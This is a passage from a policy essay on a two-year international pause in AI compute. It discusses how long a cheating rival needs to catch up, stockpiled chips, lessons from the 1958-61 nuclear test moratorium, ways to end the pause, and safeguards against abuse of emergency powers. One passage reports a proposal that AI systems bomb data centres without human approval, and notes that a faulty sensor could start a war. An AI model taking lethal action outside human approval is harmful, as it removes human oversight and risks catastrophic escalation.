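| 1 percent | 10 percent | about 36 months |

With a tenth of its compute, the follower could not catch up within two years. But it might not comply with the cut. If China had 2 million chips and hid 200,000 of them, it would have a tenth of its former compute and need about 25 months to catch up. If it switched all 2 million back on, it would need about 16 months, but power meters would reveal that almost at once.

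These figures may be too optimistic, because better methods can partly replace chips. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute went into developing each of 36 improvements to the first stage of training that two well-known models used. He concluded that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow such innovation dramatically. A 99 percent cut would probably slow it more than a cap on individual projects, because it would also limit how many experiments researchers could run at once. Diffusion could also speed up if spies or departing employees carried methods abroad.

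### Chips waiting to be switched on

The cut helps much less if factories keep making chips, a problem Tom Davidson raises in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Under Plan A, the United States and China would hold back AI software from about 2030 while the stock of chips grew roughly a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal then collapsed, somebody could use all those chips at once.

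Davidson is most worried about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make an explosion about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would otherwise have taken a year would take about two weeks. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to start one. Each government would then have reason to break the deal before somebody else did.

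A compute pause would leave a smaller stockpile because it would be shorter. The table applies the same estimate to a world that starts with 20 million chips.

| Chip production during the pause | Chips after one year | Chips after two years | Speed-up after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories stop | 20 million | 20 million | None |
| Factories keep making 1.6 million a month | 39 million | 58 million | 2.1 times |
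| The stock keeps doubling every nine months | 50 million | 127 million | 3.6 times |

The estimated speed-ups are probably too high. One reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* pointed out that some research steps take a fixed amount of time. If an experiment needs a week to produce a result, more chips will not make it finish sooner.

The history of other technologies also gives some reassurance that AI would not quickly catch up after a pause. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for technologies that stopped for outside reasons and then quickly caught up. The closest case was the land speed record, which stood still during the Second World War, made no significant progress until 1963, and then jumped once drivers could get jet engines. The article suggests that a ban drives away investors and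 talent and reduces demand for the paused technology's main input, which for AI is chips. That is plausible for a long ban, but during a two-year pause with a known end date, companies might keep buying chips to be ready for the restart.

Governments could prevent this by stopping deliveries or by refusing to connect new data centres to the grid. At the power use assumed earlier, the extra 107 million chips in the last row of the table would need almost 130 gigawatts, so most of them could not run without new connections.

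Davidson leans towards limiting hardware first and letting software advance slowly, because governments can add chips later much more easily than they can destroy them. He admits that this has drawbacks, since progress through more compute is probably safer than through new methods, and methods leak to secret projects more easily than chips do. For a short pause, though, his argument for flexibility is convincing, because a government can reverse a halt on new chips in a month but would struggle to reverse a sixfold increase in the stock.

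### The nuclear test moratorium

The nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961 is the best-documented case of a pause that ended before its treaty was ready. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003).

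The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all rushed through more nuclear tests before negotiations opened on 31 October 1958. A week later, in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower complained that the Soviet Union was still testing. AI companies would have a similar reason to hurry through their largest training runs if they knew when a compute pause would start.

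The scientists had not settled who would staff the posts or how an international body would decide on inspections, and the negotiators argued about both for years. New American data then suggested that underground tests were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had thought. The data turned out to be misleading, but by then they had deepened the dispute.

American public debate about the nuclear testing moratorium was "almost nil" for the first year, according to Time's *The Atom Nuclear Test Debate*. That changed when New York's governor, Nelson Rockefeller, called for new tests as the deadline of 31 December 1959 approached. Two days before the moratorium expired, Eisenhower (1959), in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to announce any tests in advance. The moratorium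 lasted another 20 months without a firm American commitment to it.

The negotiators nearly concluded a nuclear test ban treaty in the spring of 1960. They agreed to ban most tests and suspend small underground ones, and left the number of inspections and the length of the suspension to a summit in Paris that May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, ending the chance of an agreement.

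Meanwhile, the Soviet military had growing reasons to test, especially for its work on missile defence. According to the State Department's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), American intelligence analysts thought that Moscow had decided to resume testing in late July 1961, when the Berlin crisis added a political reason. They also thought it had been preparing test sites for many months. The Soviet Union then carried out more than 40 tests in two months.

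The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks of the start of the Soviet series, but did not resume atmospheric tests until late April 1962, almost eight months after the series began. In Gan's model, an eight-month delay would rule out an agreement from the start, because the leader would need a 14.9-month window and would have only 12 months.

In an address published by the White House as *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), President Kennedy argued that a free society cannot keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that may never happen, or keep large laboratories on standby until another country breaks an agreement. He promised never again to offer a moratorium without inspections. During a compute pause, governments could reduce this problem by paying AI engineers to do permitted safety research, which would keep experienced teams together. A rival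 would know that those teams could quickly return to frontier training, which should discourage it from cheating.

Inspectors at the Soviet test sites might have seen the preparations months before the first explosion. Inspectors in a compute pause should also look for preparations, such as new cooling equipment at a closed data centre or engineers called back to work.

### Choosing how the pause ends

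Governments should decide how a pause will end before it begins, when neither side yet knows who will want to leave early.

| Way to end the pause | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | A late cheat has little time to profit | The pause ends even if nothing is ready |
| Renewal by vote | Governments can respond to events | One side can leave at every vote |
| Release in steps | More chips run only as safeguards start working | One late measure can delay everything |
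| Automatic return to restriction | A violation has consequences without new talks | A false alarm can shut down lawful work |

If governments renew the pause by vote, its survival depends heavily on what happens when they disagree. Suppose two governments vote every three months, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of wanting to continue at each vote. The pause has a 23 percent chance of surviving the seven votes in two years if both must agree to renew it, and a 93 percent chance if both must agree to end it. But under the second rule, a government may refuse to join because it could not leave on its own.

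AI Impacts expects temporary bans to last longer than planned, because the coalition that won the ban still exists when the ban is due to expire, while the banned industry has less money to fight it. This seems less likely for AI, because the companies with idle chips would be among the richest in the world and their governments would be watching each other. The interim deal with Iran shows that rivals can extend a pause several times, but inspectors were already at work there.

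Lifting the pause in steps would give both sides a reason to finish the institutions. Ordinary services could get more chips once inspectors had checked the large sites, businesses could get more once meters and network taps were working, and frontier training could restart once developers met the safety criteria. A government that wants its chips back will be lenient in judging whether a measure works, so a practical test would help. Each side could secretly set up ten mock violations for the other's inspectors, who would have to find at least nine. Inspectors who usually catch only half of such violations would have about a 1 percent chance of passing.

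The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a useful precedent for restoring restrictions automatically. Any participant could report a serious violation, and UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Iran's friends on the council could not protect it with a veto. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025 and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China refused to recognise them. A compute agreement could also restore restrictions automatically, starting by switching off the most recently released chips.

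If a violator refused to switch its chips off, the other side would need a stronger response. Plan A relies on the threat that each country could destroy the other's data centres. Davidson doubts that a government would carry out this threat, because the violator would already be ahead and both countries would lose most of their compute. He suggests that, as the stock of chips grows, highly reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but a faulty sensor could start a war. For a short pause, Gan's response is more believable. The other side would restart its own programme, though this is also dangerous because it ends the pause.

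The two sides would need a way to settle disputes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an article critical of Plan A, argues that the plan has no agreed procedure for this short of destroying compute. In one scene of the scenario, the American president and Xi Jinping shout at each other over a new training method until Xi gives in. A Plan A co-author replied that even this would be better than today's situation and invited a better design. The agreement behind a compute pause could at least set deadlines, perhaps three days for an explanation, ten for an inspection and thirty for a ruling, and require the disputed chips to stay off in the meantime.

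The best choice is probably for governments to combine a two-year limit with a stepwise release of chips before then and one extension that both sides must approve. The extension should come with stricter monitoring because the time available to catch cheating may have shrunk. In Gan's example, a follower cheats at month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later. The inspectors have met a standard of detection within a year, but the follower overtook the leader 8.61 months after it began cheating.

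### Powers that outlast the emergency

The opposite danger is that the pause ends but the powers behind it remain. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors have renewed it every year for more than four decades. An expiry date forces a vote, but legislators can still vote to keep the powers. Congress gave 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act an expiry date at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in March 2006.

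An office that knows where every large group of chips is, and can switch them off, would have far more power than those laws gave. A president could use the office to threaten a newspaper's cloud provider or shut down a rival's campaign software. The threat would grow as more of the economy came to depend on AI, even if officials seldom used this power.

Monitoring adds the risk of surveillance. The critical article on Plan A objects that the plan's network taps could let governments read almost everything people ask AI systems. Plan A would let some services operate without keeping records, but the article notes that governments could drop this protection and keep the rest of the plan. The Plan A author replied that other plans carry the same danger, and that the proposal would still work if many more services were private. This is a fair defense of choosing Plan A over other plans, but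 governments could still remove the protection just as easily.

A two-year pause on industrial chips would give governments little reason to search people's homes. If they kept extending it, they would have more reason every year, because ordinary computers would become capable of more. Some people fear that enforcing a long ban on AI would take a global police state, because research could move to countries with weaker rules and better methods might eventually make dangerous AI possible on a home computer. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* replies that such fears have not come true for other technologies.

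### Guards and their limits

The RAND-led paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that verification could concentrate information and power. Among other safeguards, it recommends requiring several parties to approve each enforcement action.

The number of approvals matters. Suppose approvers decide independently, and each has a 10 percent chance of accepting an abusive order and a 90 percent chance of accepting a justified one.

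| Approval rule | Abusive orders that pass | Justified orders that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 10 percent | 90 percent |
| All of three | 0.1 percent | 73 percent |
| Three of five | 0.9 percent | 99 percent |

Requiring three of five approvers to sign is the best rule here, because no single approver can block a justified order. But real approvers would not be independent. If one government appointed all five, or if three were close allies, the extra signatures would add little protection. The United States and China might also agree to use the system against a third country, and their two signatures would then not protect that country.

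Approvals also take time. If five officials need a week to decide whether to shut down a suspicious cluster, a 100,000-chip training run could be about a quarter complete by then. The rules should therefore depend on how much harm a mistake would do. One inspector could order a 48-hour shutdown of a training cluster, while a longer one would need agreement from three of five approvers. A hospital's chips should stay on unless the hospital has a replacement.

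National laws need their own safeguards. A legislature could make the emergency powers expire with the pause and require a new law, not just a renewal vote, to bring them back. It could also keep the chip register separate from the contents of AI conversations, make officials delete inspection data after a set period, and let chip owners challenge orders in court. A government that controlled both the legislature and the courts could remove all these safeguards. Foreign inspectors would be little help, because their job would be to check that chips were off, and they might not object if a government switched off its critics' chips first.
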